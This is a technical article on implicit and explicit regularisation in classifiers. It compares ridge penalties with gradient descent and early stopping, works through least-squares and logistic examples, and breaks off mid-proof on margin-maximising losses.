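# Implicit and explicit regularisation in neural classifiers: small-norm solutions from a penalty and from gradient descent

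## Two ways to choose among classifiers that fit the data

Regularisation is anything in a training procedure that favours some solutions over others. It matters most when a model has more weights (adjustable numbers) than training examples, because such a model can usually fit its data in many ways, and these fits can behave very differently on new inputs. Explicit regularisation adds the preference to the training objective, most often as a penalty on the size of the weights. Implicit regularisation comes from the training algorithm. Even without a penalty, gradient descent ends up at one particular fit, which depends on the algorithm and sometimes on the starting point. Many papers call this "implicit bias", but Sutherland (2024), in *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, prefers "regularisation" because "bias" suggests a fault and the effect is often welcome.

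A vanishing penalty and a very long run of plain gradient descent lead to the same solution for some classifiers but not for others. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Scores, losses and perfect fits

A classifier computes a score $f(x; w)$ from an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and its weights $w$. The sign of the score gives the label, $+1$ or $-1$. With $K$ classes, the model computes $K$ scores and the largest one gives the label. The simplest model is the linear classifier, $f(x; w) = w \cdot x$. Appending a constant 1 to every input gives this model an intercept. A small drawback is that the size of $w$ then includes the intercept, whereas the standard support vector machine leaves it out of the size (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017, *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*).

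Multiplying the score by the correct label gives the signed score $z_i = y_i f(x_i; w)$ of training example $i$, which is positive exactly when the classifier gets that example right. Counting mistakes is no use as a training objective for gradient descent, because the count is flat almost everywhere. Training instead minimises the empirical risk, the average of a smooth loss $\ell$ over the $n$ examples:

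$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i).$$

The logistic loss is $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$. It is about 5 at $z=-5$, 0.69 at zero and 0.007 at $z=5$. For large $z$ it is almost exactly $e^{-z}$, a property called its exponential tail. The cross-entropy loss extends the logistic loss to $K$ classes. For an example of class $y$ it equals $\log(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{f_k - f_y})$, so it depends only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the others. With two classes, it is the logistic loss of the single gap. The squared loss $(1-z)^2$ differs importantly in that it is smallest at $z=1$ and rises beyond it, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling as $z$ grows.

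Training data are separable if some setting of the weights gives every example a positive signed score. For a linear classifier, the data are always separable when the inputs are linearly independent and have more dimensions than there are examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) show in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that if the inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$, the equations $Xw = y$ have a solution for any labels $y$. They have infinitely many solutions, because adding any vector perpendicular to all the inputs to $w$ leaves every training score unchanged.

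A neural network can have the same freedom without being large. Zhang and colleagues build a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights that fits any labelling of $n$ distinct points. Its hidden units compute $\max(a \cdot x - b_j, 0)$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. They pick a direction $a$ along which the $n$ points have different positions, sort the points by position, and put one threshold $b_j$ just below each. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point only the first two, and so on, so they can solve for the output weights one at a time.

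A linear classifier can also separate its data when there are fewer dimensions than examples. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied logistic regression with Gaussian inputs as $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio. Above a sharp threshold for $d/n$, the logistic risk has no finite minimiser, with probability one in the limit. Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that a finite minimiser exists exactly when the data are not separated, a result restated in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023).

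### Norms and the margin

A norm measures the size of a weight vector. The Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm, $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$, is the vector's ordinary length, and $\|w\|$ without a subscript means this norm. The $\ell_1$ norm, $\sum_j |w_j|$, is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\max_j |w_j|$, is the largest absolute value. The vectors $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ have the same Euclidean length, but the first has half the $\ell_1$ norm and twice the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the second. So preferring a small $\ell_1$ norm tends to concentrate the weights on a few inputs, while preferring a small $\ell_\infty$ norm tends to spread them out.

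The margin of a classifier is its smallest signed score over the training set. Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles the margin and changes no label, so the useful quantity is the normalised margin, $\min_i z_i / \|w\|$. With the Euclidean norm this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, provided the classifier makes no mistakes. The maximum-margin solution is the direction that makes it as large as possible. For separable data and a linear classifier, finding that direction is the same problem as finding the smallest weights that give every example a signed score of at least 1:

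$$\max_w \frac{\min_i y_i\, w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|} \;=\; \max_w \left\{\frac{1}{\|w\|} \,:\, \min_i y_i\, w\cdot x_i = 1\right\}$$

$$=\; \frac{1}{\min_w \left\{\|w\| \,:\, y_i\, w\cdot x_i \geq 1 \text{ for all } i\right\}}.$$

The first line holds because rescaling $w$ doesn't change the ratio, so we can fix the numerator at 1. In the second line, "equal to 1" can become "at least 1" because any weights with a smallest score above 1 could be scaled down to a smaller norm and still satisfy the constraint. The resulting problem is the hard-margin support vector machine, and this equivalence is why the literature uses "large margin" and "small norm" almost interchangeably. Both lines hold for any norm.

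The answer depends on it even with a single training example. Take $x = (2, 1)$ with label $+1$, so the constraint is $2w_1 + w_2 \geq 1$.

| Norm to minimise | Smallest weights | Their norm | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $(0.4,\ 0.2)$ | $1/\sqrt5$ | $\sqrt5$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $(0.5,\ 0)$ | $1/2$ | $2$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $(1/3,\ 1/3)$ | $1/3$ | $3$ |

The $\ell_1$ solution gives the second input zero weight, and the $\ell_\infty$ solution gives both inputs equal weight. Each margin is a distance to the boundary, but in a different norm. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, cites Mangasarian's theorem that dividing the unnormalised margin by the $\ell_p$ norm of the weights gives the distance to the boundary in the $\ell_q$ norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $\ell_2$ margin is therefore a Euclidean distance, the $\ell_1$ margin an $\ell_\infty$ distance,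 and the $\ell_\infty$ margin an $\ell_1$ distance.

### Two procedures and two paths

The explicit procedure minimises the penalised risk,

$$\hat w_\lambda = \arg\min_w \; L(w) + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Other norms can take the place of the Euclidean one. The minimiser is always finite. With all weights at zero the logistic risk is $\log 2$, so no minimiser can have a penalty above that, and $\|\hat w_\lambda\|$ is at most $\sqrt{\log 2/\lambda}$. For a linear classifier the minimiser is also unique, and any competent solver will find it.

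The implicit procedure drops the penalty. It starts from chosen weights $w_0$ and repeats the gradient-descent step

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with the gradient over a random batch of examples. Letting the steps shrink towards zero turns the recursion into a differential equation, $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$, known as gradient flow. It is easier to analyse, and $T$ steps of gradient descent correspond to time $\eta T$.

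In practice people minimise the penalised risk by gradient descent as well, so the two procedures can differ by a single term in the code. The gradient of $\lambda\|w\|^2$ is $2\lambda w$, and a step on the penalised risk is therefore

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\, w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t).$$

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction before the usual gradient update. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) trace the method to Hanson and Pratt (1988). They state that it is equivalent to an L2 penalty for plain stochastic gradient descent, provided the decay rate changes with the step size, but not for optimisers such as Adam that rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

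Each procedure traces a curve through the space of weights. The regularisation path is the set of all $\hat w_\lambda$ as $\lambda$ falls from very large values towards zero. The weights are near zero when $\lambda$ is very large. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, instead define the path by minimising the risk subject to $\|w\| \leq B$ and letting $B$ grow, but their results are the same for either version. The gradient-descent path is the sequence of weights that training passes through, indexed by stopping time. If training starts with all weights at zero, both curves start at the same point.

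Stopping early and penalising harder both keep the weights near their starting point, and one can say roughly how the two settings correspond. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, match $T$ steps to the penalty strength $\lambda_T = 1/(\eta T)$. For any smooth convex risk and a small enough step size they prove

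$$L(w_T) + \frac{\lambda_T}{4}\|w_T - w_0\|^2 \;\leq\; \min_w \left\{ L(w) + \lambda_T \|w - w_0\|^2 \right\}.$$

Gradient descent stopped at step $T$ therefore reaches a penalised objective value no larger than the minimum of the same objective with four times the penalty. The inequality compares only objective values, so the weights themselves may differ. It also measures size from $w_0$ rather than from zero, so a run that starts far from the origin resembles a penalty that pulls the weights towards $w_0$.

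### Weights that grow without bound

With the squared loss and more dimensions than examples, the perfect fits form a flat set of finite points, and gradient descent converges to one of them. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts this with separable classification, where the risk has no finite minimiser at all. Soudry and colleagues prove it in a few lines. Let $v$ be any vector that separates the data. Then

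$$v \cdot \nabla L(w) = \frac1n \sum_i \ell'(z_i)\, y_i\, v\cdot x_i < 0$$

at every finite $w$, because the logistic loss always slopes downwards and every $y_i\, v\cdot x_i$ is positive. The gradient is never zero, so there is nowhere for gradient descent to stop. The risk tends to zero only as every signed score tends to infinity, and the weights have to grow without bound to get there. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the penalised solution runs off to infinity as well.

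Gradient descent therefore has no limit whose norm could be small, but the direction $w/\|w\|$ can converge, and this direction determines all the labels of a linear classifier. Ji and colleagues therefore compare the limiting directions of the two paths. For gradient descent with the logistic loss, Soudry and colleagues proved that the limit is the maximum-margin direction. This is also the direction of the smallest-norm weights that give every training example a signed score of at least 1.

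Direction and length move at very different speeds. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, splits the weights into a length $r$ and a direction $u$, for which gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -u \cdot \nabla L, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -\frac1r \left(I - uu^\top\right)\nabla L.$$

Only the part of the gradient perpendicular to $u$ changes the direction of the weights, and the factor $1/r$ makes that change slower when the weights have a large norm. The gradient also shrinks as the fit improves.

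The single example $x = (2,1)$ can be solved exactly. Let $s = w \cdot x$ be its score. Gradient flow on the logistic loss from zero weights satisfies $s + e^s = 1 + 5t$, and the penalised solution satisfies $s(1 + e^s) = 5/(2\lambda)$. In both cases $w$ is a multiple of $x$, so the two paths follow the same ray, and the score grows only like $\log t$ or $\log(1/\lambda)$. At $t = 100$ the score is about 6.2. The penalty that produces the same score is $\lambda \approx 0.0008$, about twelve times weaker than the rule $\lambda = 1/t$ gives, so the rule is only a rough guide even here. With more examples, the two paths can also diverge before they reach the limit.

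Each procedure may converge to a point, a direction or, for deep networks, something weaker than an optimum. The starting weights can affect the result of training even when they don't affect the limit. Suppose training on the single example starts from $w_0 = (-1, 2)$, which is perpendicular to $x$. The gradient always points along $x$, so this component never changes. Under the squared loss, it remains in the final solution. Under the logistic loss, the growing multiple of $x$ eventually dominates it, but the weights are still 39 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction at $t = 100$ and 18 degrees away at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, warns that the same can happen in networks, where the limit may be independent of the starting weights even though the result at any practical training accuracy depends on them.

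Training stops at a finite time, so the behaviour at finite $\lambda$ and finite time matters as much as the limit. At these settings the weights have a definite length, which affects the predicted probabilities because logistic regression converts a score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the label is $+1$. In the one-example problem, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ gives a probability of 0.91 and an unpenalised run stopped at $t=100$ gives 0.998, although both produce the same decision boundary if the run starts from zero weights. A comparison at finite settings therefore has to cover length as well as direction. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) bounds both the difference in norm and the angle between early-stopped gradient descent and the penalised solution.

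## Least squares: both solutions written out exactly

With labels of $\pm1$, the squared loss $(1-z)^2$ of a linear classifier equals $(y - w\cdot x)^2$, so training the classifier amounts to least-squares regression on the labels. Both procedures then have closed-form solutions at every penalty strength and every stopping time. The formulas hold for any numerical target $y$, and they are tidiest with a factor of one half on both the loss and the penalty:

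$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\|Xw - y\|^2, \qquad \hat w_\lambda = \arg\min_w \; L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The rows of $X$ are the $n$ inputs. The penalised version is known as ridge regression.

### The fit nearest the starting weights

Suppose there are more dimensions than examples and the inputs are linearly independent. The gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac1n\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i,$$

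a weighted sum of the inputs. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds some combination of inputs to the weights, and $w_t - w_0$ never leaves the span of the data. *Fit without fear* (2021) uses this observation to identify the limit of training. With a small enough step size the error on the training set shrinks geometrically to zero, so the weights converge to a perfect fit $w_\infty$. Any other perfect fit $w'$ gives the same training scores, which means that $w' - w_\infty$ is perpendicular to every input, and hence to $w_\infty - w_0$. By Pythagoras,

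$$\|w' - w_0\|^2 = \|w_\infty - w_0\|^2 + \|w' - w_\infty\|^2.$$

So gradient descent converges to the perfect fit nearest its starting point, a result that *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) takes as its model for what happens in nonlinear problems. The limit is

$$w_\infty = w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}(y - Xw_0),$$

and from $w_0 = 0$ it is the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Stochastic gradient descent has the same limit, because each of its steps also adds a multiple of an input. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves this for any step size up to the smallest value of $1/\|x_i\|^2$.

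Paik and colleagues get to the same place without using the span. The inequality behind their comparison of penalised objective values says that, for any convex smooth risk, a small enough step size and any reference point $z$,

$$L(w_T) - L(z) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2\eta T}\left(\|w_0 - z\|^2 - \|w_T - z\|^2\right).$$

The proof adds up the changes in squared distance to $z$ over all the steps. If $z$ is a perfect fit, the left side can't be negative, so $w_T$ is at least as close to $z$ as $w_0$ was. This holds for every perfect fit, however far away, and the only perfect fit that satisfies all these constraints is the one nearest $w_0$.

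For ridge regression, setting the gradient of the penalised objective to zero shows that $\lambda w$ is a combination of inputs. The solution therefore lies in the span of the data too:

$$\hat w_\lambda = X^\top(XX^\top + n\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalised solution becomes the smallest-norm fit. Gradient descent started from zero and run indefinitely converges to the same fit, so the two solutions match in length as well as direction. They match only because gradient descent started at zero, as a case with one training example shows.

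For a single input $x = (1,2)$ with target $y = 5$, the perfect fits form the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Gradient flow from zero moves along $x$ to $(1,2)$, the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, 2.24. (The fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(0, 2.5)$.) From $(3,0)$ the initial score is 3, and adding $0.4x$ raises it to 5, so the flow ends at $(3.4, 0.8)$, with $\ell_2$ norm 3.49. The starting point $(3,0)$ is the sum of $(0.6, 1.2)$, which is parallel to $x$, and $(2.4, -1.2)$, which is perpendicular to it. Training changes only the parallel part. Both endpoints have zero training error, but on the new input $(1,0)$ the one reached from zero predicts 1 and the other predicts 3.4.

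To get the second answer from ridge regression, one has to centre the penalty on the start, replacing $\|w\|^2$ by $\|w - w_0\|^2$. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, gives the solution in closed form. For the example, the alternatives are:

| Procedure | $w_0 = (0,0)$ | $w_0 = (3,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow from $w_0$, $t = 0.2$ | $(0.63,\ 1.26)$ | $(3.25,\ 0.51)$ |
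| Gradient flow from $w_0$, $t \to \infty$ | $(1,\ 2)$ | $(3.4,\ 0.8)$ |
| Ridge centred on $w_0$, $\lambda = 5$ | $(0.5,\ 1)$ | $(3.2,\ 0.4)$ |
| Ridge centred on $w_0$, $\lambda \to 0$ | $(1,\ 2)$ | $(3.4,\ 0.8)$ |
| Ridge centred on zero, $\lambda = 5$ | $(0.5,\ 1)$ | $(0.5,\ 1)$ |

The ridge solution in the last row doesn't depend on the start, but a run of gradient descent on the ridge objective does until it has converged. Under gradient flow, the perpendicular part $(2.4, -1.2)$ decays like $e^{-\lambda t}$, while the error along $x$ decays like $e^{-(5+\lambda)t}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the example is fitted almost perfectly by $t = 1$, but the perpendicular part takes until about $t = 460$ to fall to 1% of its original size. Stopping a weakly penalised run as soon as the training error is low therefore gives nearly the same solution as running without the penalty from the same start.

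### How much each direction shrinks

With more than one example, the data determine some directions in weight space better than others. The eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ separate them. The eigenvalue $s$ of a direction is the mean squared size of the inputs along it. Let $c^*$ be the component of the smallest-norm fit along one eigenvector, and $c$ the component of the current weights. Gradient flow from zero obeys $dc/dt = -s(c - c^*)$, and the ridge solution satisfies $s(c - c^*) + \lambda c = 0$. Hence

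$$c_{\text{flow}} = (1 - e^{-ts})\,c^*, \qquad c_{\text{ridge}} = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\,c^*.$$

Both procedures shrink the smallest-norm fit towards zero, and both shrink it most where $s$ is small. With the rule $\lambda = 1/t$, the fractions of $c^*$ are:

| $ts$ | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$ | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Gradient flow | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.99995 |

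The worked example has a single relevant direction with $s = \|x\|^2 = 5$, so $\lambda = 5$ and $t = 0.2$ fall in the column $ts = 1$. Ridge gives $0.50\,(1,2)$ and the flow gives $0.63\,(1,2)$. The gap is more serious at $ts = 10$, where ridge still misses the target by 9% and the flow misses it by less than 0.01%.

No choice of $\lambda$ as a function of $t$ makes the two factors equal for every $s$, as Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, point out. One can still solve for the penalty that each direction would need separately, and the answer is

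$$q_t(s) = \frac{s}{e^{ts} - 1}.$$

They prove that the stopped flow is the exact minimiser of $L(w) + \tfrac12 w^\top Q_t w$, where $Q_t$ is the matrix with the eigenvectors of $X^\top X/n$ and the eigenvalues $q_t(s)$. Early stopping in least squares is therefore equivalent to a quadratic penalty whose shape depends on the data. The eigenvalue $q_t(s)$ is close to $1/t$ in directions where the inputs hardly vary, and it falls off exponentially in directions where they vary a lot. In the worked example $q_t(s)$ is 2.91, so stopping at $t = 0.2$ gives the same solution as ridge with $\lambda = 2.91$. They also give a version for $k$ discrete steps, which replaces $e^{ts}$ with $(1-\eta s)^{-k}$.

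The two solutions also correspond to different Bayesian priors. Ridge is the best guess if we believe, before seeing the targets, that the true weights are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction. The stopped flow is the best guess under a normal prior with variance proportional to $(e^{ts}-1)/s$, which makes larger weights more likely in the directions where the inputs vary most. If the true weights follow that pattern, early stopping should have an advantage.

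A relation in the other direction explains why the ridge row of the table is always the lower one. Ridge is an average of the flow over random stopping times, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda$:

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\,(1 - e^{-ts})\,dt = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}.$$

Jolakoski, who credits the identity to Tibshirani, interprets it as gradient flow that returns to zero at random times with rate $\lambda$, and shows that the average position is the ridge solution. The fraction $1 - e^{-ts}$ rises quickly at first and then flattens, so short runs lower its average more than long runs raise it. The average is therefore below the fraction's value at the average time.

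### Which one predicts better

Suppose the targets are $y = Xw^* + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the estimated weights then splits into a sum over directions. For the flow, a direction in which the true weights have component $w^*_s$ contributes

$$(w^*_s)^2 e^{-2ts} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\frac{(1-e^{-ts})^2}{s}.$$

The first term is bias, the part of the signal that training has not fitted. The second is variance, the noise that it has fitted. For ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$, the same terms have $1/(1+ts)$ in place of $e^{-ts}$. Ali and colleagues compare the two methods term by term. The flow's bias is never larger than ridge's, since $e^{-x} \leq 1/(1+x)$. The flow's shrinkage factor is at most 1.2985 times the ridge factor, so its variance is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large. The flow's total error is therefore never more than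 1.69 times that of ridge, for any inputs, true weights and stopping time.

If the true weights have no preferred direction, ridge with the right $\lambda$ is the best method. Even then, gradient descent stopped at the best time has at most 1.22 times the error of ridge. In the paper's simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 Gaussian features, the two minimum errors differed by only 0.4%. When the two paths were matched by the norm of the weights instead of by $\lambda = 1/t$, their errors stayed within 0.5% of each other along the whole path. The paper has no theory for why this matching works so much better.

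Paik and colleagues use their inequality to derive error bounds for both procedures, including for logistic and Poisson regression. For well-behaved inputs, both bounds on the error relative to the best weights of norm at most $b$ are of order $b\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. The bound for gradient descent is half that for ridge, but because these are upper bounds, the difference is little evidence about which method is better. Neither method performed consistently better in their experiments. They also found one problem where the two paths coincide exactly, which is minimising a linear loss over probability weights with either a multiplicative form of gradient descent or a relative-entropy penalty.

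A classifier needs low error on new inputs, but neither result fully covers them. Paik and colleagues keep the inputs fixed, and Ali and colleagues could prove the factor of 1.69 for new inputs only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. For every problem in a broad class and every $\lambda \geq 0$, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent has at most a constant times the excess error of ridge, where excess error is the error beyond the noise in the new target. The stopping time is usually the familiar $\eta t = 1/\lambda$. The exception is when the data are so uninformative that ridge fails as well, and then gradient descent meets the bound without any training.

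In this class, the true relation must be linear, and the noise must have mean zero and a variance bounded above and below. After rescaling to unit covariance, the input coordinates must be independent with light tails, which Wu and colleagues call somewhat restrictive. The signal must not exceed a fixed multiple of the noise, and the constant depends on that multiple, so it can be larger than 1.69. The class also has a symmetry condition, which they regard as a technicality.

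The reverse is false, because ridge can be worse by a factor that grows as a power of $n$, even with the best possible $\lambda$. Suppose the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall like $\mu_i = i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$. Let $r \geq 0$ measure how strongly the signal is concentrated in the leading directions, by requiring that $\sum_i \mu_i^{1-2r}(w_i^*)^2$ stays bounded. The best error rate that any method can guarantee is $n^{-2ar/(1+2ar)}$, so the problem gets easier as $r$ grows.

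Ridge misses that rate when $r > 1$, as a rough calculation shows. The leading direction alone contributes a bias of about $\lambda^2 (w_1^*)^2/\mu_1$, so the bias can't fall faster than $\lambda^2$ however simple the target is. The noise contributes roughly the number of directions with $\mu_i > \lambda$, divided by $n$, which is $\lambda^{-1/a}/n$. Balancing the two gives $\lambda \approx n^{-a/(1+2a)}$ and an error of $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$, which doesn't depend on $r$. This limit, known as saturation, arises because ridge needs a small $\lambda$ to avoid shrinking the strong directions, but a small $\lambda$ makes it fit more noise in the weak ones. Gradient descent avoids saturation because its bias in a strong direction falls exponentially in $t$, so it can learn the signal there and stop before it fits much noise elsewhere.

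| Method | What one tunes | Best possible rate when | Rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Penalty $\lambda$ | $r \leq 1$ | $n^{-2a/(1+2a)}$ |
| One-pass stochastic gradient descent | Step size | $r \geq (a-1)/(2a)$ | $n^{-2r}$ |
| Gradient descent | Stopping time | Every $r \geq 0$ | – |

(The rates for stochastic gradient descent ignore logarithmic factors.)

Ridge is polynomially worse than gradient descent, but the difference is modest at realistic sample sizes. For $a = 2$ and $r = 2$, the rate exponents are 0.80 for ridge and 0.89 for gradient descent. If the constants are equal, ridge's error is about 3.4 times larger at a million examples. Within this family of problems, the ratio of the two rates is always smaller than $n^{1/3}$.

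### When the smallest-norm fit is already too small

One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses each example only once. Its weakness in the table comes from a lack of training time. When $r$ is small, the signal lies in weak directions, and $n$ steps of a stable size are too few to learn it. Full gradient descent can run for any number of steps, but it can still do much worse than one-pass stochastic gradient descent. Wu and colleagues construct a problem where one direction has variance $n^{-0.9}$ and carries the whole signal, and at least $n^2 - 1$ others have variance $1/d$ each and carry none. On this problem, the excess error of gradient descent is at least of order $n^{-0.2}$ at every stopping time, while a single stochastic pass achieves $(\log n)/n$.

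The weak directions jointly cause the problem. Their variances add up to about 1, so every input has a component of length close to 1 that is nearly perpendicular to all the other inputs. Gradient descent can reduce its error on an example by using this component instead of the signal. This has the same effect on the strong direction as a ridge penalty of $1/n$, which leaves a fraction of about $n^{-0.1}$ of the signal unlearned, and squaring that fraction gives the $n^{-0.2}$. More training doesn't help, because the smallest-norm fit also leaves this fraction unlearned, even when the labels contain no noise. In a single pass, each example is used before gradient descent has reduced the error through that example's own component, so it still contributes to learning the strong direction.

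Wu and colleagues also show that full gradient descent stays within a constant factor of the stochastic version if the eigenvalues fall quickly and without a long flat tail, as they do under an exact power law. This condition essentially excludes the spectra that allow "benign overfitting", where a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well. Full gradient descent can do worse than the stochastic version on those spectra.

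When the smallest-norm fit has shrunk the signal too much, a positive penalty and an early stop both make the problem worse, since both multiply its components by factors below one. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes noisy classification problems in which training the squared loss to a perfect fit beats every earlier stop. The best ridge penalty can be negative. Wu and colleagues allow only $\lambda \geq 0$. They conjecture that gradient descent keeps its advantage without that restriction if the step sizes are large enough to make the weights oscillate, but they leave the question open.

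Nobody seems to have settled that conjecture, but Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Negative-Ridge Endpoints*, shows that stopping is useful on the negative side too. A negative penalty $-\nu$ multiplies each component by $s/(s-\nu)$. This is above one, as intended, but it is largest for the weakest directions, where it mostly amplifies noise, and it blows up as $\nu$ approaches the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Zhao instead runs gradient descent on the negatively penalised objective and stops it. The factor becomes

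$$\frac{s}{s-\nu}\left(1 - e^{-(s-\nu)t}\right),$$

which is finite for every $s$ and exceeds one only in the leading directions. In a model with a few strong directions of variance $\mu_h$ and a flat tail of variance $\mu_T$, its error is of order $\mu_T/\mu_h$ under suitable conditions, against at least $\sqrt{\mu_T/\mu_h}$ for any admissible negative ridge penalty. This is a hybrid of the two routes, with an explicit term in the objective and a stopping time, and it needs held-out data to choose both.

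### Reading the penalty off the trained weights

The formula for $Q_t$ came from solving the training dynamics, which is rarely possible outside least squares. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the penalty instead. They assume that the trained weights $\hat w$ minimise the training loss plus an unknown penalty $R$. At a minimum the two gradients cancel, so $\nabla R(\hat w) = -\nabla L(\hat w)$. The right side is easy to compute, so one can choose a family of candidate penalties and fit its coefficients by regression, with one equation for each weight.

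In the worked example, a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ fits perfectly when gradient flow starts from zero, but poorly when it starts from $(3,0)$. Starting from zero and stopping at $t = 0.2$ gives weights $(0.63, 1.26)$ and a negative gradient of $(1.84, 3.68)$. The negative gradient is an exact multiple of the weights, with factor 2.91, so the fit recovers the value of $\lambda$ found above. Starting from $(3,0)$ and stopping at the same time gives weights $(3.25, 0.51)$ and a negative gradient of $(0.74, 1.47)$. These are not parallel, and the best fit, $\lambda = 0.29$, accounts for only a third of the squared length of the gradient. The poor fit indicates that the candidate family is wrong, here because the penalty should be centred on the starting point.

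Rudoler and colleagues ran the same kind of test on least squares with 1,000 examples and 10 features, stopping after 500 steps. The matrix $Q_t$ has 55 free entries and one trained model gives only 10 equations, so they pooled models trained on 10 different datasets and recovered the matrix that Ali and colleagues predict. They also fitted a diagonal matrix to a single model. It did not match the theory, but training to convergence with it as an explicit penalty reproduced the early-stopped weights exactly. Ten free coefficients can satisfy ten equations, so reproducing the weights of one run does not prove that the penalty is the right one.

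In deep ReLU networks trained with known $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties, the method recovered both strengths well in the middle of the range. It did worse when the penalties were so weak that they left little trace, and when they were so strong that most weights were close to zero, because the smoothed $\ell_1$ penalty resembles an $\ell_2$ penalty there. The method could also measure a penalty that comes from the finite step size. Barrett and Dherin had shown that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ follows the gradient flow of $L + \tfrac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$ more closely than that of $L$, so the estimated coefficients could be checked against that formula.

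Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, was harder to match with a ridge penalty. Theory for linear models describes dropout as a kind of adaptive $\ell_2$ penalty, so Rudoler and colleagues fitted a single ridge coefficient to digit classifiers trained at different dropout rates. In narrow networks the coefficient rose sharply at high dropout rates, but it explained only a small part of the gradient. Retraining the networks with the fitted ridge penalty instead of dropout did not recover the original test performance.

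## Logistic regression on separable data: how the tail of the loss decides the limit

In least squares, both procedures end at finite weights. With the logistic loss and separable data, the weights grow without bound, and only their direction can converge. Late in training every example has a large positive score, so the direction depends on the tail of the loss, meaning its behaviour at large scores. With an exponential tail, the gradient weights an example scoring 100 about 150 times as heavily as one scoring 105. With the loss $1/z$, where $z$ is the score, it weights the first example only 10% more heavily. The few examples with the lowest scores therefore control the direction under an exponential tail, while every example continues to influence it under $1/z$.

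### What a vanishing penalty needs from the loss

Rosset and colleagues asked in 2003 which losses lead to the maximum margin when the penalty goes to zero. They minimise $\sum_i \ell(z_i) + \lambda\|w\|_p^p$ for a loss that never increases with the score. Their condition is that for some $T > 0$, possibly infinite, and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{\ell\big((1-\varepsilon)z\big)}{\ell(z)} \to \infty \quad \text{as } z \text{ rises to } T.$$

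Under this condition, lowering the score by a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ must eventually multiply the loss by an arbitrarily large factor. For $e^{-z}$ the ratio is $e^{\varepsilon z}$, which tends to infinity, and the logistic loss behaves the same way. For $1/z$ the ratio is always $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, so the condition fails. The hinge loss of support vector machines, $\max(0, 1-z)$, satisfies the condition with $T = 1$, because the loss is zero at $z = 1$ but positive for any smaller score.

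If the data are separable and the loss meets this condition, any limiting direction of the penalised solution has the largest possible $\ell_p$ margin. To prove this, we first consider the case $T = \infty$. A long enough separating vector makes the loss as small as we like, and a small enough $\lambda$ then makes its penalty small too. The minimum of the objective therefore tends to zero as $\lambda \to 0$, so every score, and hence the length of the solution, tends to infinity.

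Now compare two directions $u$ and $v$ of norm 1 whose margins satisfy $m_u > m_v > 0$. At length $r$, every example scores at least $r m_u$ under $u$, and at least one example scores exactly $r m_v$ under $v$. Hence

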